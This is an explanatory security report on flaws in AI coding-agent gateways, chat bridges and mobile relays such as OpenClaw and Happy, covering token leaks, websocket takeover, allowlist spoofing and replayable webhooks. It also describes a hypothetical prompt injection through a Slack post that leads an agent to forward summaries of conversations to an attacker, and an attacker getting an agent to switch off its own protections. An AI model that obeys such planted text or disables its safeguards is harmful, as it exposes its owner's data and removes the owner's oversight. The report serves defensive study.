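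OpenClaw's gateway had a fault at the same point, where a client first connects. The gateway can require a shared token or password, and it also checks each device's identity. The owner normally has to approve a new device once, in a step called pairing. In versions before 2026.2.2, a client could skip the device check, and so avoid pairing, by sending any token, valid or not. According to GCVE (2026), the code checked only whether a token was present (CVE-2026-28472).

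According to the record, an attacker could "potentially" gain an operator's access in vulnerable deployments. If a gateway validated the token at a later step, the attacker would presumably have failed there. As with OpenClaw's Tailscale flaw, assessors disagreed about the attack's difficulty. VulnCheck rated it hard to carry out and scored the flaw 8.1, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it easy and scored the flaw 9.8. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, and the fixed version's number dates it to early February, before details of the flaw became public on the 14th.

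### What browsers allow between sites

The OpenCode flaw let websites access a server that listened only on the user's own computer. Browsers normally restrict such access through the same-origin policy, which stops code on a web page from reading data from another origin, meaning another combination of protocol, hostname and port. Without this policy, a page from any site could use a visitor's existing bank login to fetch their statements. The policy also stops a public website from reading data from a service on localhost.

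A server can relax the policy through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a set of response headers that tell the browser which other sites may read its data. The browser checks whether the server permits a request before sending any that a simple web form couldn't make. OpenCode's early server permitted every site, which removed a protection that its users' browsers would have provided.

*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) explains that websockets have no such protection. The browser starts a websocket with a web request that includes the page's origin, but it doesn't ask for CORS permission or withhold the replies. The server has to check the origin and refuse pages it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, a page from any website can exchange messages with the server for as long as the page stays open.

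Listening only on loopback doesn't protect a control server from malicious web pages, because their connections come from the browser on the owner's computer and look as local as those from the owner's command-line tool. Tunnels and reverse proxies also make outside connections look local, but a malicious page can reach the server even if the owner hasn't set up any remote access.

### CVE-2026-25253: a link that sent the token away

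OpenClaw's dashboard stores the gateway's access token in the browser so that the owner doesn't have to enter it each time. The dashboard also accepted a gateway address in the link that opened it. It connected to that address as soon as the page loaded and sent the stored token along, as OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) describes. An attacker could therefore obtain the token of anyone who had logged in to the dashboard by getting them to open a prepared link or visit a malicious site.

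The attacker's next step depended on how the owner reached the gateway. If it had a public address, for example through a tunnel, the attacker could log in from anywhere with the stolen token. If it was on loopback, the attacker had to go through the owner's browser. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that the gateway didn't check the origin of websocket connections, so a malicious page could connect to it from the browser and log in with the token the page had just obtained.

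The token carried administrator rights, including control over the permission prompts. In the demonstration, depthfirst used the gateway's settings to turn the prompts off and make the agent run commands on the host instead of in a container, so the attack didn't need a flaw in the container. OpenClaw's prompts and sandbox limit what a misled model can do, but they don't protect against someone who can change their settings. The whole attack took milliseconds, and the owner only had to open the page.

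Two teams found the flaw independently, both with the help of AI. depthfirst's code-analysis system flagged it, and a researcher at the company worked out how to exploit it through the browser. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) reports that Hackian, an AI tester at the security company Ethiack, attacked a running installation and found the token leak in about an hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack reported the leak on the evening of 26 January and proposed a fix the next day at the project's request. The fix entered OpenClaw's main code on 28 January, about 51 hours after the report.

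Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis* gives a faster time of less than 24 hours from the first report to the patch, which doesn't fit Ethiack's timeline. Version 2026.1.29 came out within about a day of the fix entering the main code, which may explain the figure. Branquinho's post is also dated 29 January, so owners had little or no time to update before the method became public.

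Since the fix, the owner must confirm a new gateway address before the dashboard connects to it. An owner who approves the attacker's address without reading it would still give away the token. Updating also doesn't cancel a token already stolen, so depthfirst advises replacing any that may have leaked. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) also recommends keeping the dashboard in a separate browser profile and avoiding untrusted sites while logged in to it. The everyday profile then has no stored token for a link opened there to send.

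### ClawJacked

The confirmation step dealt with the leaking token, but web pages could still connect to the gateway. On 26 February, Oasis Security published an attack on OpenClaw that needed no token and became known as ClawJacked. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer whose gateway listens on loopback behind a password. The developer opens a malicious page, which connects to the gateway, guesses the password and takes control of the agent. Nothing on the screen shows the attack.

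By then, the gateway checked the origin of some websocket connections. Luz, who led the research, found that it did so only for clients that identified themselves as the dashboard or the web chat. OpenClaw's developers had exempted the command-line tool and the phone apps because they don't run inside a web page. But the gateway relied on each client to identify itself, so code on a web page could avoid the check by identifying itself as the command-line tool.

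The gateway's limit on password guesses didn't stop the attack because it exempted connections from loopback. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes. It also didn't log failed attempts from loopback. In Oasis Security's tests, a web page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 100 common passwords in less than a second and a list of 100,000 in roughly five minutes.

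After guessing the password, the page could register as a trusted device, because the gateway automatically approved new devices connecting from loopback. This gave the page administrator rights, so it could instruct the agent, read conversations and logs, and change the rules for approving commands. It could also add a scheduled job that would keep running after the owner closed the page. The gateway hid stored passwords and keys when it displayed its configuration, but an attacker could ask the agent to look for credentials elsewhere.

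Oasis Security presents this as a takeover from any website, with no user interaction. The OpenClaw maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw serious but says the attack worked only if the owner opened the page and the gateway used a password that the attacker could guess in a reasonable time. A long random token would have withstood the guessing. The maintainers describe more accurately who was in danger, but many phone users may still have been at risk, since a short password is much easier to type on a phone than a random token.

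OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after the report. The gateway now checks the origin of browser connections even if the client identifies itself as something other than a browser. It limits password guesses from browsers, including those over loopback, and no longer pairs browser clients automatically, except for the dashboard.

ClawJacked is CVE-2026-32025, although Admin By Request gives it the same number as the leaking token, CVE-2026-25253. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the password guessing and the missing origin check, gives 2026.2.25 as the fixed version and links to the maintainers' advisory. Both that advisory and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* credit the user luz-oasis. CVE-2026-32025 appeared in the database only on 19 March, three weeks after Oasis Security's post, so the confusion may have begun before the flaw had its own number.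 Someone who relied on the shared number could have installed 2026.1.29 and wrongly believed that both flaws were fixed.

The ClawJacked fix did not change how connections through a trusted reverse proxy worked, and another flaw turned up there in March. Before version 2026.3.11, the gateway didn't check the origin of browser connections that arrived through such a proxy, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32302* (2026). A page from an untrusted site could connect through the proxy, take on the identity of the logged-in user and open a session with administrator rights. This flaw concerns remote users more directly than ClawJacked does, because they are the ones who put a proxy with a login in front of the gateway.

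### The browser's local-network permission

Browsers have begun to restrict this kind of connection. MDN's reference page *Local network access* describes a feature that sorts addresses into public, local and loopback. If a public website tries to connect to a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission and blocks the connection if the user refuses. Loopback and the rest of the local network have separate permissions, and sites that don't use HTTPS can't obtain either.

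Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, in October 2025, but at first only for ordinary web requests. It should therefore have given some warning of an attack on OpenCode's HTTP server, but it did not cover the websocket attacks on OpenClaw. On 19 February 2026, a week before Oasis Security's post, *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced that the prompt would also cover websockets. The change arrived with Chrome 147 in April, according to Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets*, and applies to other browsers built on the same code.

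Luz found that Firefox had begun to check websockets in January, but by default only for people who had chosen its strict tracking protection. Safari had no such prompt, but it blocked unencrypted websockets from encrypted pages, even to loopback, so ClawJacked would not have worked there from an ordinary HTTPS site. QZ, which makes a printing tool that websites reach over localhost, says that Firefox's prompt can remember the user's decision and that Apple has made no official announcement for Safari.

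Chrome's permission prompt depends on the user understanding it. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* quotes the wording as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." This sounds like a request to find a printer and doesn't mention that a coding agent with shell access may be listening, so some people will click Allow. Those who ignore the prompt are safer, because Chrome treats ignoring it a third time as a refusal, according to QZ.

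The permission also covers only connections from a public site to a more private address. In CVE-2026-25253, the dashboard sent the token the other way, to a server on the internet. MDN's list of restricted requests also doesn't include opening a link, so the token could still leak from an unpatched gateway. If the gateway has a public tunnel address, the browser treats it like any other website and shows no prompt. The feature most helps people who keep the control server on loopback.

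### Which flaws attackers have used

Of the flaws described here, only CVE-2026-25253 is on a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Severity scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, so a high score is not evidence that anyone has attempted an attack.

| Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | Public since (2026) | Known attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
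| OpenCode's missing login, CVE-2026-22812 | 8.8 | 1.0.216, at least for websites | 12 January | None in the advisories |
| OpenClaw's leaking token, CVE-2026-25253 | 8.8 | 2026.1.29 | 29 January | On VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws |
| OpenClaw's unchecked token, CVE-2026-28472 | 8.1 or 9.8 | 2026.2.2 | 14 February | None by 9 March, according to CISA |
| claude-hovercraft, ZDI-26-124 | No score in the advisory | No fix | 25 February | None in the advisory |
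| ClawJacked, CVE-2026-32025 | 7.5 | 2026.2.25 | 26 February | None, according to CISA |
| Claude Code UI's git settings, CVE-2026-31861 | 8.8 | 1.24.0 | 10 March | None in the advisory |
| Claude Code UI's git functions, CVE-2026-31862 | 9.1 | 1.24.0 | 11 March | None in the advisory |
| Claude Code UI's forgeable login, CVE-2026-31975 | 9.8 | 1.25.0 | 11 March | None in the advisory |
| OpenClaw behind a trusted proxy, CVE-2026-32302 | 8.1 | 2026.3.11 | 12 March | None in the advisory |

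On 3 February, CISA knew only of a proof of concept for CVE-2026-25253, a demonstration that an attack works, according to GCVE (2026). The University of Toronto wrote the next day that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation. According to Exploit Intel, a site that tracks attack code, VulnCheck added the flaw on 19 February to its list of vulnerabilities it considers exploited. The entry doesn't identify any victims or give their number.

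Attack code is easy to find. Exploit Intel links to 11 items for this flaw, although it classes only four as working demonstrations. Most of the others are write-ups, and it marks two as suspicious, which is a reason to be careful about downloading attack code. The page also gives a statistical model's estimate of the chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days, which is 0.09 percent. GCVE's figure from the same model was about 24 percent on 11 October. A change this large is a reason not to treat either figure as a record of past attacks.

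Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* blames CVE-2026-25253 for part of the damage to OpenClaw users, but the incidents it describes are supply-chain attacks that use fake installers and malicious plugins and don't require the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* reports that CISA lists no exploitation of ClawJacked.

People have tried to take over gateways directly. Pillar Security set up a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that within minutes or hours it received takeover attempts in the gateway's own protocol. Some visitors posed as the dashboard, ignored the chatbot and targeted the functions that control it. Pillar's decoy drew much more capable visitors than the decoy dashboard, which received a few generic probes in May and June. This may be because Pillar imitated the gateway itself rather than a web page on Cloudflare's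 shared servers.

A decoy of this kind can't detect an attack through the owner's browser, because the connection to the gateway comes from the owner's own computer and never crosses the internet. Before version 2026.2.25, the gateway also didn't log failed password guesses from loopback, so an owner who suspects such an attack from that period won't find the guesses in its logs.

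## Chat apps as a remote control

A chat bridge can work without a public address or an open port. The user's computer connects outward to the chat company to collect new messages, so internet scanners can't find the bridge. The bridge must still check whether each sender is allowed to command the agent, and it can rely only on the sender information the chat company provides. OpenClaw's developers got this check wrong on several platforms.

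### From a message to a command

To connect OpenClaw to Telegram, the user creates a bot account with BotFather, Telegram's tool for making bots, and copies the access token it supplies (the bot token) into the gateway's settings. The gateway then repeatedly requests new messages from Telegram's servers, a method called long polling. OpenClaw's guide, *Telegram*, also describes a webhook mode, in which Telegram sends each message to a web address that the user provides. This mode usually needs a reverse proxy or a tunnel so that Telegram can reach the address.

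Suppose the owner asks the bot on Telegram to run the tests. Telegram delivers the message with the sender's account number, display name and, if there is one, username. An adapter, the part of the bridge written for one chat platform, checks these details against an allowlist of people who may command the agent. *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that the adapter then works out which session the message belongs to and passes it to the gateway's queue. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that the choice of session depends partly on who sent the message. A mistake about the sender can therefore also put a message into the wrong conversation. The agent runs the tests and replies through the same adapter to the same chat.

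Permission prompts can also go through a chat app. By default, OpenClaw sends them to an approver's private Telegram chat, identifying the approver by account number, and they expire after 30 minutes. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that in the default setup for a single trusted operator, commands on the host run without approval prompts, so many owners will never see one. The allowlist is then the main check between a text message and the shell.

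Other bridges follow the same pattern. CoClaw's *Telegram Bridge* takes a bot token and the owner's account number, then lets the owner edit files and run terminal commands from a phone.

OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp as a linked device on the user's own account, so it can read the user's conversations with everyone and send messages in the user's name. A malicious WhatsApp library inside the bridge could do the same. By contrast, a Telegram bot receives the private messages people send to it and, in groups, the messages Telegram's privacy setting allows.

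### The bot token and the chat company

OpenClaw can read the bot token from its configuration file, from a separate file or from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Other software running under the owner's account, including the agent when it runs without a sandbox, can reach all three.

Anyone who obtains the bot's token can read the messages people send to the bot and reply in its name. They can't pass as the owner, because the allowlist checks for the owner's account number and their messages would carry the bot's. But they could send the owner a false progress report or a harmful link, and the owner would have little reason to doubt it.

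Telegram lets only one program at a time collect a bot's messages by long polling. According to OpenClaw's guide, persistent conflict errors mean that something else is using the bot's token, which could be a thief or a forgotten second gateway. A thief who only sends messages would not cause these errors. If the token leaks, the owner can have BotFather issue a new one, which invalidates the old one.

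The token also helps protect OpenClaw's dashboard, which an owner can open inside Telegram. Telegram supplies a signed statement of who is opening it, and the gateway uses the bot token to check the signature. A leaked token therefore weakens this login, although an outsider would still have to reach the dashboard's Tailscale address.

Conversations with a Telegram bot are not end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram can read the owner's instructions, the agent's replies and any source code in them. Slack and Discord can also read ordinary text messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end between the owner and the gateway, but the company still learns who writes to whom and when. By default, OpenClaw's progress updates on Telegram show only a short label for each action, but a permission prompt contains the command itself, so a password in a command can end up in the chat history.

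The bridge also depends on the chat company to identify senders. If the company's servers report that a message came from the owner's account, the adapter has no independent way to verify this.

### What 190 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 190 security advisories, or notices of flaws, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 25 February 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 117 followed between 18 and 25 February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group. Suwansathit's team sorted the advisories by the part of the program at fault and by the method of attack. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix to see what the original code had wrongly trusted.

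Chat adapters account for 35 of the advisories, across 15 platforms. Only the rules for approving commands (46) and the gateway's connections (40) have more. These totals partly reflect where people looked during four busy weeks, and they don't show how many owners used each adapter. The study's explanation of how the same mistakes arose in different adapters is more useful than the totals.

Thirteen of the 35 flaws let people bypass an allowlist because the adapter identified users by something that can change. Every Telegram account has a permanent number, but a username is optional and its holder can give it up. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted either. If an owner listed a friend's username and the friend later released it, the next person to register it could command the bot. The developers knew the adapter accepted usernames, since one of their automated tests checked that a listed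 username got in. The fix reversed that test's expected result.

OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 on one scale and 6.9 on another. Since version 2026.2.14, the allowlist has accepted only account numbers. OpenClaw also added a repair command that looks up the number for each username already on a list. If a username had changed hands before the repair, the command would presumably record the new holder's number, so owners should check that each number is the one they meant to allow.

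Ten more advisories describe failed checks on incoming webhooks. Anyone who discovers a webhook's address can send data to it, so the gateway must verify that each event comes from the chat or phone company. Many companies sign their events for this purpose. OpenClaw's optional voice plugin can receive events from Twilio, a service that connects phone calls to software. Twilio's signature covers the webhook's public address, but behind an ngrok tunnel the gateway sees a loopback address instead, which complicates the check. To work around this, the plugin had a compatibility setting that accepted loopback requests without a valid signature. With this setting on, anyone who knew the public address could forge events, as with the BlueBubbles webhook.

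The fix in version 2026.2.14 reconstructs the public address from the forwarding headers and then checks the signature properly. OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) explains that the owner had to turn on both the plugin and the setting, and describes the public ngrok address as typical of development work. Suwansathit and colleagues' statement that exceptions of this kind often disabled the check in production is therefore too broad for Twilio.

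The plugin had other gaps of this kind. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26319* describes how the check for Telnyx, another phone service, could let every request through if the owner hadn't entered Telnyx's public key. The fixed version refuses requests in that case. GitLab's *webhook verification may be bypassed behind certain proxy configurations* covers setups where the gateway relied on forwarding headers from untrusted sources.

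The remaining 12 advisories concern adapters that admitted the right sender or service but then leaked secrets or passed unsafe content to the agent. The Telegram adapter, for instance, wrote the bot token into its logs when the owner turned on detailed logging. People often turn on detailed logging to diagnose a problem and then share the log with whoever is helping them, which would give that person control of the bot account.

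The paper traces all three groups to one cause. Each adapter's developer followed the conventions of one platform, and OpenClaw had no shared code for identifying senders or checking webhooks, and no common rule about where credentials could go. The paper argues that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws. That seems right if the check had used permanent IDs, although a mistake in it would have affected every platform at once. The fixes strengthen the paper's case, because most needed no new security technology. The developers mainly deleted the code that accepted a name or skipped a signature check.

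### Recognising the owner by name or by ID

A bot on a company's chat server might identify its owner by her display name, "Maria", which she chose, or by her permanent account ID, which the server assigned.

| Who sends the message | Bot that checks the display name | Bot that checks the account ID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria, under her usual name | Accepts | Accepts |
| Maria, after changing her display name | Refuses | Accepts |
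| A colleague who has changed their display name to "Maria" | Accepts | Refuses |
| A thief with Maria's unlocked phone | Accepts | Accepts |

The colleague can change their display name to Maria's using an ordinary chat feature, without her password or a flaw in the chat server. The bot that checks names would then run the colleague's commands with access to Maria's files and credentials. Maria can prevent this by having the bot check her user ID instead, which takes a few minutes to look up. The ID check doesn't help if somebody takes over her account, so she also needs a phone lock and a well-protected chat login.

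OpenClaw's optional plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations run on their own servers, accepted a sender if either their ID or their display name matched the allowlist. An attacker could therefore bypass the ID check by changing their display name to match an entry. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.3, well above the Telegram flaw, where the attacker had to wait for a username to become free. Only people who had installed the plugin were affected. Version 2026.2.6 of the plugin no longer checks the display name.

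The mistake kept appearing after the study's cut-off date. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) reports it in the Discord adapter before version 2026.5.7. OSV's *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* (2026) reports it for Zalo, a Vietnamese chat app, where an attacker could also receive replies meant for somebody else. OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) followed in July, and Corgea's *Matrix allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* describes a similar flaw for the chat network Matrix. Discord and Matrix were already among the 13 cases from February. Either the earlier fixes missed some of the code or later changes reintroduced the mistake, and both explanations support the study's argument for a shared check.

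Shared names can cause problems in allowlists of rooms as well as people. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk room allowlist matched colliding room names* (2026) describes an allowlist that compared room names instead of each room's permanent token. Two rooms can share a name, so permission for one could extend to the other. The notice was a duplicate and has since been withdrawn in favour of the original.

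### Pairing codes, fixed IDs and signatures

Pairing keeps strangers from commanding a bot they find. OpenClaw's *Pairing* explains that when an unknown person writes to the bot, the gateway replies with an eight-character code and doesn't process the message until the owner approves the request. A code expires after an hour, and each bot account can have only three requests waiting, so unwanted requests could delay a genuine one. Pairing can't establish that the owner has approved the right person. A stranger using a colleague's name and photo will still receive a valid code and can ask the owner to approve it.

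If the owner gives the first approval on the command line and the gateway has no command owner yet, the approved sender becomes one. A command owner can change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve commands. The dashboard offers command ownership as a separate choice, so the owner is less likely to grant it there by accident. Later approvals give access to private messages only. For a bot with one user, OpenClaw recommends entering the user's account number instead of relying on earlier pairings.

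Checking the sender's fixed account number keeps out people who copy a name or pick up an abandoned username. The number can be public because Telegram attaches it to each message and the sender can't change it. But an intruder who takes over the account sends messages with the same number.

An intruder who takes over a chat account may still have access to the gateway after the owner recovers the account. An optional plugin lets a user message the bot for a setup code that enrolls a phone. If the phone connects over a secure connection, it gets full control of the gateway by default. The code works once and expires after ten minutes, but the phone remains enrolled. An owner who loses control of a chat account should therefore also check the gateway's paired devices.

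The bridge also has to check the number wherever a command can arrive. In some versions of OpenClaw, people could bypass the list of users allowed to run commands by pressing a button in a Telegram message. According to GitLab's *Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (2026), the code marked the person as authorised before it checked the list.

A valid webhook signature shows that an event came from the chat or phone company and that nobody has altered the signed parts, so a stranger who knows the webhook's address can't forge events. The setup still has to check the sender against the allowlist, because the signature doesn't show that the sender is allowed to command the agent.

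A signature also remains valid if somebody obtains a signed event and sends it again. Programs guard against replays by keeping a record of the events they have handled. GitLab's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's Twilio code recognised repeats by a label the signature didn't cover, so an attacker could change the label and make an old event look new. The code for Plivo, another phone service, had a related fault. It treated two forms of the same request as equal when checking the signature but as different when looking for repeats. OSV's *Webhook Replay via Query Parameter Reordering in Plivo V3* (2026) lists 2026.3.28 as the fixed version.

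Telegram's webhook mode uses a shared secret instead of a signature. The secret keeps out people who know only the webhook address, but anyone who learns the secret could forge an event with the owner's account number. Long polling avoids this risk because the gateway fetches the messages itself.

### Rules that are easy to misread

Eykholt and colleagues, whose attacks on two proprietary products came up earlier, also reviewed OpenClaw's design, using its code from February 2026. They credit its developers with steadily adding protections, most of which are allowlists. The researchers worry that these lists apply at several levels (the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool), with complex rules for which level takes precedence. An owner can write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended, and an automated audit may miss the error because it can't determine what the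 owner meant.

According to OpenClaw's Telegram guide, an owner can forbid the agent to write or edit files in all private chats, then add a separate entry for one contact. The separate entry completely replaces the general one, so the ban no longer applies to that contact unless the owner repeats it or another layer of rules contains it. An owner who expects the two entries to combine would unintentionally give that contact more power than anyone else.

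The review also raises a danger that better lists wouldn't remove. Because OpenClaw's main session has no sandbox by default, the agent can change its own settings and code. An attacker whose text reaches the agent in a file, a photo or a search result could in theory get it to switch off its protections. If the owner's account can use administrator commands without a password, the attacker could also change passwords and keep control of the machine. Eykholt and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the agent's power to act as the user, so no single bug fix would end it. They inferred this from the design and did not demonstrate it.

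They also could not assess one of the listed defences, formal verification, which is a mathematical check of how a program behaves. OpenClaw's developers had presented it for several components but had removed the repository that contained it.

### Group chats and shared agents

By default, a Telegram bot running OpenClaw ignores every group the owner hasn't listed. In a listed group, it responds only to senders who are on an allowlist and mention it. Since version 2026.2.25, approval for private messages no longer carries over to groups.

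These rules control who can start the agent, but not everything it reads. When an approved person mentions the bot, the gateway can include up to 50 earlier group messages by default. OpenClaw warns that its allowlists don't fully filter these messages, so text from someone who isn't allowed to command the bot may still reach the model. Owners can set the number of earlier messages to zero.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how an attacker could use a public Slack channel to make an agent leak conversations. The attacker posts an ordinary-looking message with instructions hidden in it. When the owner later asks the agent to summarise recent conversations, the agent follows the instructions and forwards the summary to a channel the attacker chose. The owner sees a normal to-do list. Pairing and allowlists would not prevent this, because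 every command comes from the right account.

This scenario is hypothetical, but other researchers have tested how well OpenClaw resists planted instructions. Jin and colleagues cite one audit in which it handled 57 percent of prompt injection cases safely. Another evaluation tested attacks on the agent's use of tools. OpenClaw defended itself in 17 percent of cases without human approval and in 19 to 92 percent with it. That range is too wide for a permission prompt to count as a dependable defense.

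Sharing an agent can expose private information even if nobody is malicious. Jin and colleagues imagine a student in a university lab who asks the agent to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Another student then asks who is free on Friday, and the agent uses the first student's private information to answer. In OpenClaw, private chats can share one main session unless the owner separates them, so the agent may use what one person wrote in a private chat to answer someone else.

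Separating the sessions doesn't fully solve this. By default, an agent with tools and no sandbox can search and read every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. Everyone who can message such an agent can also act through it, whatever their own rights on the computer. OpenClaw's developers treat neither as a vulnerability. In their view, most failures with such agents are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

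OpenClaw's earlier guidance was written for a single user. OpenClaw now also supports group chats and teams whose members trust one another. For people who don't trust one another, such as a developer and an outside client in the same chat, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways with separate credentials, preferably under different operating-system accounts or on different machines.

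## Unofficial mobile clients and their relays

Telegram can read every instruction a developer sends to an agent through a Telegram bot. Happy and some other unofficial clients promise end-to-end encryption, which protects the user from whoever runs the relay. The user still has to trust the client, because it handles every message unencrypted at both ends and its makers can change it with an update.

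### How Happy pairs a phone with a computer

Happy Coder's *How It Works* (Happy Coder is an earlier name for Happy) explains that Happy needs a relay because firewalls usually stop a phone and a laptop from connecting directly. For the relay to carry messages it can't read, the two devices need a key that the relay never receives. Happy sets this up with a QR code that one device displays and the other scans.

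The project's accounts of what the QR code contains differ. According to Happy Coder's *Security & Encryption*, the computer generates a random 256-bit secret and displays it as the QR code. In the launch announcement of August 2025, ex3ndr wrote that the phone creates the keys. Happy documentation that quotes the program's source code mentions temporary key pairs for sharing keys. The last two accounts would fit a QR code that contains only a temporary public key, which can encrypt a message but not decrypt it. The phone would use this key to encrypt the secret, and the relay would carry the result to the computer.

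The difference matters to anyone who pairs a phone while sharing their screen in a video call. If the pairing code contains the secret, a viewer who captures the screen can decrypt the user's messages. A code with only a public key doesn't reveal the secret, but the user must be sure that it came from their own computer, because scanning an attacker's code would send the secret to the attacker.

After pairing, the computer keeps the secret in a file in the user's home folder. Happy's documentation says that only the owner's account can read it. But one user, seth-with-zest, examined an installation with Claude Code and reported that every account on the computer could read the file, in *What the daemon exposes beyond chat relay*, a post in the project's GitHub discussions. Even with the documented setting, programs that run under the owner's account could read the file, and these normally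 include the coding agent.

Phones store the secret in the protected storage that iOS and Android provide. This is safer than the web version, which keeps it in the browser's local storage, where any malicious script that got into the page could read it. The documentation advises against keeping important keys in local storage.

Happy also creates a separate key for each new session and encrypts it so that only the holder of the main secret can open it. A stolen session key therefore exposes only one session, but the main secret unlocks all of them. Happy's *Encryption Layer* says that someone with the secret can decrypt all past and future messages and impersonate the user, which follows from this design. This conflicts with another page of the documentation, according to which past messages stay secure if keys leak.

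A lost phone is a serious problem because, as of April 2026, all of a user's devices shared one secret that never changed, and the user couldn't revoke one device without affecting the others. The documentation listed key rotation and separate keys for each device as future improvements. Happy's security page recommends re-pairing devices monthly to change the keys, but this wouldn't help if pairing transfers the same secret each time.

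### What the relay stores and sees

Suppose the developer on the train asks the agent to run the tests. The phone encrypts the request with the session key and attaches a tag that lets the computer detect any alteration. The relay stores the encrypted message and forwards it. The computer checks the tag, decrypts the message and passes it to the agent. The agent's replies, file contents and terminal output return to the phone the same way.

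The relay keeps these messages so that a phone can catch up after losing its signal. Users can also read a session a week later while the computer is off. Someone who breaks into the relay could therefore copy a long history as well as the current traffic, although both would be encrypted.

The relay still needs some information to deliver messages. Happy Coder's security page shows an example record containing a scrambled channel identifier, a time, a size and the encrypted content, with no name or email address. The page says the server can't correlate users, but *Encryption Layer* says the server can see who communicates with whom, and when. Since all of a user's devices share one secret, the relay can presumably tell which ones belong to the same user. It also receives the internet address of each connection, which often reveals the device's rough location.

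Message sizes can also reveal what the user and the agent are doing. A short message from the phone just after a pause is probably an approval, and a long burst from the computer probably means the agent is working. According to its security page, Happy pads messages to hide their length, but the page also lists size patterns among the things Happy doesn't protect. The encryption functions in the documentation add no padding, so the relay can probably see roughly how long each message is.

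Encryption also can't make a relay deliver messages. A compromised relay could hold back an instruction to stop, and the agent would carry on. It could also try to resend an old instruction. Happy's security page says that a unique random value in each message prevents this, but that works only if the receiving device notices the repeat. *Encryption Layer* also mentions sequence numbers, which can solve the problem if the device checks them.

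According to the security page, attackers who compromise the relay get "encrypted blobs they can't read". This claim is reasonable for stored messages as long as the client works as described. A post by seth-with-zest raised a different concern, that Happy's background program on the computer accepts seven kinds of request besides chat, including requests to run shell commands, read and write files, and list folders. According to the post, this lets the relay run commands on the user's machine.

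That overstates what the relay can do alone. According to the same post, Happy encrypts these requests, so a relay without the keys shouldn't be able to create a valid one. The finding matters more if somebody steals the main secret, because they could then run shell commands directly, bypassing the agent and its permission prompts. The post also says that chat still works with all seven functions turned off, so people who use Happy only for chat get no benefit from accepting this risk.

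### Where the encryption stops

Happy's security page lists threats that encryption can't prevent, including misuse of an unlocked phone, malware on the computer and a compromised copy of Claude Code. The later documentation adds a compromised copy of Happy itself. A malicious client could read messages before encrypting them or after decrypting them, even though the relay would carry only encrypted data.

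The web version adds another weak point, because a browser downloads the program from the project's server when the user opens the page. An intruder who controlled that server could replace the program with one that copies the user's secret. Happy's promise about a compromised relay doesn't cover this.

Information can also leave the encrypted channel through ordinary features. seth-with-zest found decrypted conversations in the computer's log files, and these files had grown to about one gigabyte in five weeks. When Happy launched, its voice feature sent speech through ElevenLabs, a voice company, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. ex3ndr said the developers chose ElevenLabs because they could configure it not to store audio or transcripts. Users who dictate instructions this way still have to trust both companies with them.

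Notifications are an easily overlooked way for session content to reach other companies. Happier's *Privacy Policy*, from another open-source client with a similar name, says that the computer sends alerts through a company called Expo, which passes them to Apple or Google. The text isn't end-to-end encrypted, so all three companies can read it. By default it includes the session title, a preview of the agent's last message and, for a permission prompt, details such as the command awaiting approval. Users can leave the text out, but then they have to open the app to see what they are approving.

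No independent audit of Happy appears to be public. Its documentation describes its encryption library, TweetNaCl, as audited, but that doesn't show that Happy uses the library correctly, and most of the doubts above concern pairing, key storage and logs. Happier explicitly claims no external audit. Snyk's *happy-coder vulnerabilities* lists no known flaws in Happy's old package itself, but this only means that nobody had added one to Snyk's database.

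### HAPI and other relay designs

HAPI stores the user's history on their own computer. Each user runs a hub there, which is HAPI's control server, with a web app and a local database. The optional public relay only forwards traffic, so an intruder there would find no archive to copy, whereas Happy's relay keeps an encrypted one. HAPI doesn't encrypt the local database, so malware on the user's computer could read old sessions without a key. The phone can't show anything unless the computer is on.

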